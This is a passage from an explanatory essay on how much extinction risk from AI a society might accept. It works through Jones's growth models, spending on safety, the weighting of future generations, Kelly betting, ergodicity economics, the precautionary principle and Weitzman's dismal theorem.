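| *γ* = 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5. This is below Jones's starting value of 6, so the society should stop at once on all three curves. That starting value is the same for every curve, so using the AI at all makes sense only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. In this model, curvature affects only how long the society should use the AI once it starts.

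Jones says his two values for the yearly risk are "completely made up". His figure of 6 for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, has better support but affects the result just as much. If a year of life were worth only three years of consumption, the best choice under log utility would be 20 years of use at the 2% yearly risk, again with a one-in-three chance of extinction.

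The value of a year of life also differs between people. With *γ* = 2, someone living on half the American average has a *v* of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Jones makes this point about poor countries in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from Stanford's business school that the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research republished. He adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Extinction would kill cautious people as well as those willing to take the risk, so averaging people's preferences hides a conflict over who gets to choose.

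Two of the model's simplifications make the AI look better than it should. The first is that growth and danger start together. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of the "weak links" in production, the tasks that slow everything else down. The dangers could come sooner, because someone who wants to cause harm needs to break only one link, for instance by using AI to hack a virology lab. If AI brought 5% growth in its early years with the same 1% risk, the ratio would be 5 and those years would not be worth the risk in themselves. They could still be worth it if they were the only way to reach the faster growth.

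The other simplification is that the economy stops growing once the AI is off. Suppose instead that ordinary growth of 2% a year continues without it, and that future welfare is discounted at 4% a year. The AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to improve anyway. With log utility, the best period of use at a 1% risk falls from 40 years to 15. With *γ* = 2, the AI is not worth using at all. A more patient society is even more cautious, because it can wait for ordinary growth to make it rich. Under log utility, the best period is 10 years at a discount rate of 2% and zero at 1%.

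### Infinite wealth and longer lives

The stopping rule assumes that people can switch the AI off. In Jones's second model they can't, so society either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The break-even risk is one minus the ratio of total welfare without AI to total welfare with it, as in the running example, where it was 1 − 60/100.

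Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and a case in which AI halves the death rate, so people live to 200 on average.

| Utility curve | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
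| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds surprisingly little when utility has a ceiling. With *γ* = 2 it raises the utility of a year of life from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would get people most of the way there eventually. Under pure log utility, by contrast, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is one reason to doubt that log utility describes what people want from extreme wealth. (Log utility also appears in Kelly betting, a rule for repeated wagers, but for a different reason.)

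The ceiling may not be fixed, because new products seem able to raise the best life that money can buy. A king a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics at any price. Economists also have no record of a whole society choosing whether to risk its survival for a 55-fold rise in consumption, so a *γ* of 2 is a reasonable assumption for such cases but still an extrapolation.

Longer lives change the result because their value isn't capped in the way the value of extra money is. A person with twice as much money gets less than twice the benefit, but a year of life gained is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%. This makes a constant stream of welfare worth a third more. For this gain alone, society could accept an extinction risk of up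 to 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%, and faster growth raises that limit by a few percentage points.

With *γ* = 2, 10% growth and longer lives, the cutoff is 29.0%, almost the same as the mean risk in the running example, so the choice would be a toss-up. Without the longer lives, the cutoff is 4.9%, and only someone who believed the most optimistic of the three models (2% risk) should go ahead. Two people could therefore agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about whether to build it, because only one of them expects it to cure heart disease and cancer.

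Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They model several ways that AI might take over society's main decisions, and consider what a benevolent planner would accept on humanity's behalf. In the 2026 revision, a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and might prefer to forgo transformative AI if that risk could not be eliminated. They report that only unbounded utility overturns this result, and that even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. Jones's figures suggest that longer lives can also overturn the result, even when utility is bounded.

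But the longer lives count in favour of the risky path only if the safe path can't provide them. Ordinary medicine might eventually halve the death rate, and so might a safer kind of AI that took longer to build. If so, the risky path only brings the cures sooner. Anyone who would live to see them either way gains much less from this than they lose from 25 percentage points of extinction risk. People who would otherwise die before the cures arrived may gain enough to justify that risk. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence, which counts only people alive now, gives full weight to what these people would lose by waiting.

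### When the yearly risk is uncertain

Jones finds that the best choice is 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and none if it is 2%, but he does not work out the best choice for someone who is unsure which risk is right. The following calculation uses his first model but is not in his paper.

Suppose each risk is equally likely and society must fix the period of use in advance. With log utility, the quantity to maximise is the average chance of survival multiplied by the utility of a year of life afterwards:

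½ (e^(−0.01*T*) + e^(−0.02*T*)) × (6 + 0.1*T*).

It is highest at about 7.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 11%. With *γ* = 2, the best period is about 11 months and the risk is 1.4%.

Splitting the difference between the two original answers would be a mistake. Twenty years of use scores 5.96, which is worse than the 6 that society gets by never starting, while 7.5 years scores 6.04. The right procedure is to average each plan's results across the two risks and then pick the plan with the highest average. Averaging the plans themselves can produce one that is bad on balance.

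Uncertainty about the yearly risk has a small effect here. Someone certain that the risk was 1.5% would choose 6.7 years, rather than the 7.5 years that someone uncertain would choose. They differ because, for the uncertain person, surviving the first few years would be some evidence that the risk is lower.

Using the AI for 7.5 years is only 0.6% better than never using it. If society could find out the true risk first, it would use the AI for 40 years in the lower-risk case and not at all in the higher-risk case, and the average result would be almost 6% better than never using it. Nearly all the benefit of the technology therefore depends on learning how dangerous it is before deciding how long to use it.

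### Paying to lower the risk

So far we have treated the risk as fixed, but people can spend money to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much safety is worth buying.

Jones begins with what people already pay to avoid death. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the nearly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

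The $100,000 is the most that removing the whole risk could be worth. How much to spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk, which Jones has to guess. In his central case, the risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and society can remove at best half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He assumes that the spending lasts ten years before the danger arrives, and he gives no weight to future generations. In the model, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

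Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities, letting the starting risk vary between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raised the central recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5%. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

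Jones's central figure of 15.8% of GDP is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value he places on a life. Spending that share every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The model seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. If all ten years' costs were counted, the central assumptions would justify no spending, because a full year's GDP, $85,000 a person, would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth $25,000. For 15.8% to be correct, the starting risk would have to be about 10% rather than 1%.

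This correction is rough, and it isn't Jones's. It still leaves a good case for large spending, because the median answer in the AI Impacts survey of researchers was 10%, although the question covered a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. But the case then depends on the higher estimates of risk, whereas Jones presents it as holding even for someone who thinks the risk is 1%. The 8.1% figure is also an average of runs that each find the best spending for someone who knows how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it. Like the 20-year compromise above, that average need not be the best choice for someone who doesn't know these things.

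Deciding whether to spend on safety is in some ways easier than deciding which path to take. In the running example, a safety programme that cut the risk by a tenth in all three models would raise the expected value of the risky path from 71 to 73.9 units, with three quarters of the gain coming from the high-risk model. Anyone who expects the risky path to be taken should want this, including people who think taking it is a mistake. Safety work can also change which path is better. With square-root utility, the risky path is not worth taking at a mean risk of 29%, but it would be if safety work reduced that risk by a little over a fifth.

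### Counting future generations

A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that the work leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. Readers who care about the distant future may agree. The objection is only partly fair, because Jones's first model does include an endless future. The people in it would all be richer if the AI went well, so counting more of them increases both the gain and the loss. Jones does acknowledge a related limitation, which is that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the first is much worse, and they should want lower cutoffs.

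Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2009, first printed in 2003) takes the impersonal view much further. With very advanced technology, a vast number of people could live happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of potential lives worth living. Even so, the essay argues that, for a utilitarian, safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress.

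If future generations count, a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a very long delay, because the future could be so long. Suppose a good future would last a billion equally valuable years. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth at least 1% of a billion years, so it would justify a delay of ten million years. If only people alive today count, the justified delay is much shorter. One percentage point of extinction risk represents about 80 million of their lives, and by Bostrom's count of daily deaths, about 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of only about 16 months.

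In Jones's singularity model with *γ* = 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, as *Astronomical Waste* would lead one to expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He shows that the effect doesn't depend entirely on this assumption. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

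Jones and *Astronomical Waste* reach different conclusions because they compare the risky path with different safe paths. In Jones's model, a society that refuses AI has shorter lives for the rest of time, while *Astronomical Waste* is about reaching the same future later. The break-even formula, 1 − *S*/*V*, shows how much this matters. If the safe path is a 50-year delay to a billion-year future, its value *S* is almost equal to *V*, and the extra risk worth taking to avoid the delay is about one in 20 million. If the safe path means giving up that future and lasting only a million years, *S* is a thousandth of *V*, and the break-even risk is 99.9%. For someone who counts future generations, whether the safe path can lead back to the better future therefore matters far more than her attitude to risk.

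These enormous numbers also depend on the danger ending at some point. If a 1% yearly risk of extinction continued indefinitely, the expected future would be about a hundred years long, and a one-point reduction in today's risk would be worth a delay of about one year instead of ten million years. *The Paradox of Doom* is named after this effect, in which people have less reason to reduce extinction risk now if they expect more of it in later years. Other critics doubt that anyone can predict the effects of today's choices over such long periods.

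Both ways of counting face moral objections. The impersonal view implies that we should let everyone now alive die of old age, forgoing any cures, if that raised humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point for the sake of people who might never exist. Many people also deny that creating a happy person is good in the way that saving one is. The person-affecting view implies that there would be nothing to regret if everyone alive agreed to have no children and humanity died out comfortably. Most people probably give some weight to both views, but even a little weight on the impersonal one can dominate the calculation if its numbers are accepted without adjustment. Jones avoids this by counting only one extra generation, though he gives no reason to stop at one.

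## Does the possibility of ruin call for a different rule?

People commonly offer two reasons for thinking that expected value gives too little weight to ruin. The first is that a gambler who keeps staking everything will eventually lose everything, however good each bet is. The second is that some losses seem too great for any number to represent. Either reason might justify refusing a risky path even when its expected value is higher than the safer path's.

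### Staking everything on a good bet

Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet on coin tosses that she guesses correctly 75% of the time. She wins as much as she staked if she is right and loses the stake if she is wrong. Each dollar she stakes becomes $1.50 on average, so staking everything every time gives her the highest average wealth, about $3.3 million after 20 rounds. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, and her chance of winning all 20 rounds is 0.75^20, or about one in 315. The average is high only because she would have more than $1 billion if she won them all.

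In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the rate at which wealth grows over many bets. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of her money each round, a win multiplies her money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Because these changes multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms. With a probability *p* of winning, the average change in log wealth per round is

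*p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives

*f* = 2*p* − 1,

the same formula that appears in *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*. A gambler who is right 75% of the time should therefore stake half her money, and one who is right 51% of the time should stake 2%.

The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 20 rounds of the 75% game.

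| Share staked each round | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10,500 | $6,700 | 0 |
| 50% (Kelly) | $86,700 | $13,700 | 0 |
| 75% | $584,000 | $4,300 | 0 |
| 100% | $3.3 million | $0 | 99.7% |

A gambler who stakes more than half her money on each bet raises her average final wealth but lowers the median. If she stakes more than about 84%, the average change in her log wealth is negative, so if she keeps betting she will almost surely end up with next to nothing, even though every bet is in her favour.

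Even the Kelly stake is too risky for many people. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives the example of 100 bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. A gambler who stakes the full Kelly share of 20% each time has a 9.3% chance of losing at least half her money, compared with 0.58% for one who stakes 8%.

### From the casino to civilisation

Some people apply Kelly's rule to technology, arguing that most inventions are good bets and that society should make many such bets because it can recover from the failures, as it did from leaded petrol and thalidomide. But building a technology that could kill everyone means staking everything at once, which a Kelly bettor never does unless she is certain to win. A civilisation that made ten such bets, each with a 50% chance of survival, would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

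Others reply that people develop a technology through many small projects, and can stop if the early ones go badly. This is a good reply where early failures do limited damage. Suppose society could take part of the risky path in the running example, so that a catastrophe would destroy only the part it staked. It starts with the safe path's 60 units, and success adds two thirds of the stake, since staking all 60 would yield 100. For a bet that wins with probability *p* and gains *b* per unit staked, the Kelly share is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. At the mean risk of 29%, this is 0.71 − 0.29/0.667, or about 27.5%. Staking that share would leave society with 71 units after a success and 43.5 after a failure.

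A country that tries a new reactor design at one remote site is making roughly this kind of bet. With superintelligence, it is much harder to see how anyone could risk only a quarter of humanity. Tests on weaker systems risk only part of what could be lost if their failures stay small, but the first system able to take over might still put everything at risk.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud, was willing to risk everything for a higher expected value. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried was prepared to play repeatedly, provided that a second Earth would double the value. When Cowen suggested that this would end in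 nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence". In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) quotes the judge at Bankman-Fried's sentencing, who described him as ready to stake all life on earth on a coin toss.

Ten rounds of Cowen's game give a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing. The average is about 1.22 Earths, so someone who values Earths in strict proportion to their number should play. But with a 51% chance of success, a single round is worth playing only if two Earths are worth at least 1.96 times as much as one (1/0.51). Anyone who thinks the second Earth would add 5% less value than the first should refuse the first round, even if it were the only one.

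Valuing outcomes in strict proportion to the good they do is sometimes right. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* describes a town where all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite and a pharmacist cures one of them, picked at random, for each gold coin. You have one coin and can make even-money bets with a 51% chance of winning. If you stake everything for up to ten rounds, each resident's chance of survival rises from one in 1,024 to one in 840. With unlimited rounds, though, betting one coin at a time gives about a 4% chance of saving everyone. Because you can save at most 1,024 people, you don't need to reach huge sums quickly, and smaller bets do better if there is time for them.

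Bankman-Fried gave a similar reason for taking large financial risks. He said his utility was close to linear in money because fixing the world's problems would cost trillions of dollars, far more than he could ever give. Constantin replies in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that even for a donor on that scale, each further dollar achieves less, since the first million-dollar grant to an organisation usually does more good than the tenth.

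### Does Kelly's rule need log utility?

Maximising the average change in log wealth is the same as maximising expected utility for someone with log utility. The economist Paul Samuelson thought Kelly's rule was nothing more than this. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he accepted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who uses a different rule, if both play for long enough, but he denied that this makes the rule best for everyone. In the 75% game, someone who only wants the highest average wealth does better by staking everything, and her advantage on that measure grows with every round. Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*.

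Abram Demski makes the argument for a general audience in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. If rounds are independent, the average of the product of two growth factors is the product of their averages. Someone who cares about average money therefore does best over two rounds, or a hundred, by making the best choice in each round separately. The same is true for log utility, because the logarithms add. Demski concludes that if you dislike staking everything a hundred times, your utility was never linear in money, and you should dislike doing it once too.

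Constantin disagrees. She derives Kelly's rule from repeated betting alone and argues that it is right for anyone who doesn't want extremely unlikely outcomes to decide their choices. After 20 rounds of staking everything, the entire average comes from an outcome with a probability of 0.3%, and after 100 rounds from one with a probability of about one in three trillion. These winning outcomes still add to the average because their probability stays above zero after any finite number of rounds, and the winnings grow faster than the probability shrinks. Constantin describes them as having zero probability in the long run, and one of her readers objected that events with zero probability cannot add anything to an average.

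Kelly's rule also gives the highest median wealth in the long run, which is another way to defend it without mentioning utility. But Demski points out that the median is a poor guide to risk in general, because it stays the same however bad the worst 49% of outcomes become. It can also fail to reflect large gains. In his example, a fair coin triples your stake on heads, and you lose the stake on tails. If you stake half your money on each of 100 tosses, the median result is 50 heads, which leaves you with the $100 you started with. But 51 heads leave $400 and 49 leave $25. Those two results are each almost as likely as 50 heads, and they average $212.50.

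*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) works out which outcomes matter for different investors over a long horizon. Someone less risk-averse than log utility implies should plan for an unusually lucky mix of good and bad years, and someone more risk-averse should plan for an unusually bad one. Both mixes become less likely as the horizon lengthens, yet the choice still depends on them. The paper takes no position on whether people should want this. Paul Samuelson was right that Kelly's rule does not follow from expected utility in general, but it is still a sensible rule of thumb for money, where log utility is a plausible approximation.

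For extinction, log utility is a much stranger assumption. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if catastrophe leaves nothing, a person with log utility in the total value at stake must refuse any risk of it, however small and whatever the reward. (In Jones's growth models, by contrast, death ends the years in which people enjoy their consumption, so the loss is finite.) Kelly's rule therefore rejects the risky path under all three models, including the one with a 2% risk, and would reject it even if the risk were one in a billion. Someone who finds this too strict cannot use Kelly's rule to justify caution when the risk is 29%.

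### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators, who developed ergodicity economics, make a broader claim. A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel copies of it equals the average of one copy over a long time. The main example in London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* is a coin toss that raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you keep playing, you will lose about 5% a round in the long run. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) argue that expected utility therefore has no connection with what any individual experiences over time. They propose a model in which people maximise the long-run growth of their actual wealth.

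Economists have mostly rejected this. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that expected utility ranks probability distributions without assuming anything about averages over time, so a person can use it for a decision she makes only once. They also give a case where maximising growth leads to an absurd choice between two processes. The first is certain to divide $10,000 by a thousand in each of three rounds, leaving a fraction of a cent. The second has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, and otherwise ends with essentially nothing. Maximising average growth means choosing the first, because the second's tiny chance of an extreme fall dominates the average of the logarithms.

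Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory on the standard problem of dividing savings between shares and a safe asset. Ergodicity economics gives the fraction in shares that maximises growth, while expected utility theory gives that fraction divided by the investor's degree of risk aversion. The two agree only when that degree is 1, which is log utility. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, acknowledges that his solution to that gambling puzzle is mathematically equivalent to using log utility, but he thinks that time explains why the logarithm is the right function. Toda also complains that ergodicity economics offers no answer for someone who earns a salary and spends some of her money along the way. Calling it pseudoscience seems harsh, since Toda describes a prediction that researchers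 could test.

One experiment offers some support. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants behaved roughly as though they had log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and linear utility when gambles added to or subtracted from it. Doctor and colleagues, who discuss an early version, reply that the multiplying gambles were harder to work out and that people become more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. In any case, how people gamble with about $150 in a laboratory is weak evidence about how much risk of extinction a society should accept.

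### One decision or many?

Even if time averages were the right guide to repeated bets, they might not apply to a decision that people make only once. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), Peters notes that a time average is meaningful in practice only if the system has time to go through the relevant part of its range. A society that dies after launching superintelligence would not have that time.

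In a single decision, the usual defences of Kelly's rule also lead to opposite advice. One is that the rule maximises the median result, and the other is that it maximises expected log utility. In the running example, someone who maximised the median would take the risky path whenever the risk was below 50%, because the median result would then be success. Someone who maximised expected value would accept a risk of up to 40%, and someone with log utility would accept none. The median and log utility approaches agree on a long series of bets because typical growth and average log growth become the same as the bets accumulate.

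Few decisions are entirely one-off, though. A government that accepts a 29% risk today because the expected value is favourable will have the same reason to accept it next time. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, the post Demski was replying to, the blogger doesn't claim to know his own utility function, but he wants his actions "to be repeatable without risking ruin". This is a sensible test of a policy, and expected value can include it if we add up the consequences of the whole policy instead of looking at each step separately.

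Suppose society must get through ten steps to reach the 100 units, and stopping beforehand would leave it with 60. The total risk must still be below 40%. If the steps are independent and equally dangerous, each can carry a risk of at most 1 − 0.6^(1/10), or about 5%. A society that compared each step with the 40% limit would accept far too much risk. It should apply the ordinary rule to the total risk, which requires knowing how many steps there will be.

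Repeating a bad bet doesn't make it good either. In an earlier paper, *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson considered whether someone who refuses a favourable bet once can sensibly accept a long series of the same bet. He proved that she can't if she would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth she might reach along the way. She may be nearly certain to come out ahead over a hundred bets, but she could also lose a hundred times as much as she could on one.

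### Ten steps under one unknown model

The chance of surviving repeated risks depends on whether they share a cause. Ten steps with independent risks of 29% leave a chance of survival of 0.71^10, or 3.3%. If one of the three models governs every step, the chance is much higher:

(0.98^10 + 0.80^10 + 0.35^10)/3 = (81.7% + 10.7% + 0.003%)/3 = 30.8%.

The model with a 2% risk accounts for 27 of these 31 percentage points. The model with a 65% risk accounts for almost none, because a society facing that risk would rarely survive even three steps.

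| Number of steps | Survival with independent 29% risks | Survival under one unknown model | Part of that survival due to the 2% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 46% |
| 3 | 36% | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 31% | 88% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 23% | 98% |

Sharing a model raises the chance of survival because it concentrates the disasters in the same worlds. When the risks are independent, every society faces the same danger at every step, and almost none survive. When the risks share a model, societies in the most dangerous world die early, so later steps that would also have been fatal do no further harm, while most societies in the safest world survive.

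Eden and colleagues call the mathematics behind this the Laplace principle. When several quantities each shrink at a constant rate, the one that shrinks slowest eventually makes up nearly all of their total. They trace a similar result about discount rates to Weitzman in 1998. If the right rate is constant but unknown, we should discount the very distant future at the lowest rate we think possible.

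Each success also lowers the estimated risk of the next step, to about 4% after ten successes. This relies on the steps being alike. If each new AI system is much more capable than the last, surviving the earlier ones provides less evidence about the danger of the next, and 4% may be far too low.

A shared model improves the odds of survival, but not enough to justify starting on a risky path that needs more than one step. Two steps under one unknown model carry a total risk of about 43%, which is already above the 40% limit. The better odds may still reassure a society that has no choice but to continue.

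### Ruin as an infinite loss

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors argue that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for risks of ruin. People who keep taking such a risk, however small, will eventually be ruined and lose whatever they had gained. The paper treats the harm from ruin as effectively infinite, so there is no point in multiplying it by a probability and comparing the result with the benefits. When an action might cause irreversible harm on a global scale, they argue that whoever proposes it should have to show with near certainty that it is safe.

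Taleb and his co-authors try to keep this rule narrow. They think ordinary risk management is suitable for nuclear power stations, because an accident does local damage, but not for genetically modified crops, which can spread through ecosystems everywhere. They also reject the objection that the rule would stop anyone from crossing a road, because a pedestrian's death doesn't end humanity. Superintelligence that might escape human control would clearly fall under the rule.

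Repeated risks lead to certain ruin if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero. But if the risk is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all future years is less than 2%. Whether a civilisation can survive indefinitely depends on whether it can keep lowering its risks, and some risky technologies might help it do so.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad creates a larger problem, because it makes every nonzero chance of ruin count the same. A one-in-a-trillion chance and a 65% chance both give an infinite expected loss. Nearly every large action could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so this approach either forbids nearly all of them or needs another rule to decide which possibilities count.

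Treating catastrophe as a very large but finite loss justifies strong caution without this problem. In the running example, the break-even risk is 40/(100 − *C*), where *C* is the value of catastrophe. At the mean risk of 29%, the safe path is better if *C* is below about −38. Refusing the risky path even at a 2% risk requires *C* to be below −1,900, which makes catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as success is good. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations may believe this, and using a finite value lets her state how bad she thinks catastrophe is, so that others can disagree with her estimate.

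### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In his 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman derived an infinite expected loss from standard economic assumptions. His argument starts from uncertainty about how much the planet will warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide. Scientists have to estimate both the likely warming and how far off that estimate might be, and they have limited data for either. Averaging over this uncertainty gives a probability distribution with a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

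Weitzman combined this tail with a common utility function, in which relative risk aversion stays constant as people become richer or poorer and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He showed that the expected benefit of a little extra future consumption can then be infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything now to provide it.

A simple example shows how this happens. Let today's consumption be 1 and let utility be −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that consumption falls to a half, a 1/4 chance that it falls to a quarter, a 1/8 chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before but its utility is twice as negative, so each adds −1 to expected utility. The sum is −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which falls without limit. If the chances were instead 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, each a quarter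 of the one before, expected utility would be −3.

The infinity disappears if consumption can't fall below some floor, but expected utility then depends on where the floor is. In the example, it is −11 with a floor at about a thousandth of today's consumption and −21 with a floor at a millionth. With somewhat stronger risk aversion (utility of −1/(2*c*²)), the same change of floor moves it from about −1,500 to −1.6 million. No evidence could establish which floor is right. Weitzman recognised that some limit was necessary. He thought analysts should be much less confident in cost-benefit results that depend on how they treat the worst outcomes, but he didn't conclude that society should spend everything on climate policy.

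William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He objected that such a utility function implies that society should pay almost any amount to avoid negligible risks. In the example above, someone facing a one-in-a-billion chance that her consumption will fall to a billionth of its present level should give up half her income to remove that risk. Nordhaus added that society can learn about the climate and change its policies as it goes, though this reply works better for slow warming than for a catastrophe that leaves no time to react.

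In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck argued that the shape of the tail matters less than Weitzman thought. If there is a limit to how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth, the expected benefit is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. He also pointed out that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes, including pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and society can't spend an unlimited amount on preventing each of them.

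According to Eden and colleagues, Antony Millner reviewed the responses in 2013 and concluded that the weakest part of Weitzman's argument was its utility function. That seems right, at least for extinction. The infinite loss in the theorem comes from survivors with almost no consumption, because the function assigns their lives a value far below that of death. If extinction is the worst outcome and its value is finite, the theorem does not apply.

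Bounding utility removes the infinities but leaves many hard choices. A reader of *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* suggested using a bounded utility function to refuse games like Cowen's. Its author replied that this would rule out endless doubling but not a single bet with an even chance of a million Earths or none. A person with bounded utility would still accept that bet if they thought a million Earths would be more than twice as good as one.

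### Tiny probabilities

Constantin suggests treating any sufficiently unlikely event as impossible. This would stop a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast loss or gain from determining the choice. Demski finds the idea interesting but calls it a hack. Nobody has a principled way to choose the cutoff, and small risks add up. Someone who ignores every risk below two in a million and takes a million independent one-in-a-million risks has a 63% chance of disaster. Any cutoff should therefore apply to a whole policy rather than to each step separately.

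It is usually better to look for evidence that puts an upper limit on the risk than to treat ruin as infinitely bad. When people feared that particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have produced similar or more energetic collisions for billions of years. There is still a tiny chance that this argument contains a mistake, and someone who treated ruin as infinitely bad would have to oppose the experiments because of that chance.

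None of this justifies ignoring AI risk at the levels in the running example. Even the most optimistic of the three models gives a 2% chance of catastrophe, and most people would take a 2% chance of dying very seriously. A person can reject every argument that relies on one-in-a-trillion risks and still think 2% is too high.

### When either path can end in ruin

So far we have assumed that the safe path carries no risk, but in practice it carries some. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10% chance of ending in the same catastrophe. The table shows how the highest acceptable risk on the risky path changes with the value assigned to catastrophe.

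| Value of catastrophe | Break-even risk if the safe path is certain | Break-even risk if the safe path has a 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 46% |
| −100 | 20% | 28% |
| −1,000 | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| −10,000 | 0.4% | 10.4% |

As catastrophe becomes worse, the figure in the last column approaches 10%, not zero. Someone who cares about avoiding ruin above everything else would choose whichever path is less likely to lead to it. She would refuse the risky path at the mean risk of 29%, but she would take it if she learned that the 2% model was right, even if success offered nothing beyond what the safe path provides.

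Taleb and his co-authors partly answer this by arguing that life on Earth has survived natural hazards for a very long time, so the yearly risk from nature must be low. But we can infer little from that record about nuclear war or engineered pandemics, threats that have existed for less than a century or have yet to happen. Requiring near certainty that a path is safe would therefore rule out the safer path too.

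## How can one choose when no single probability can be defended?

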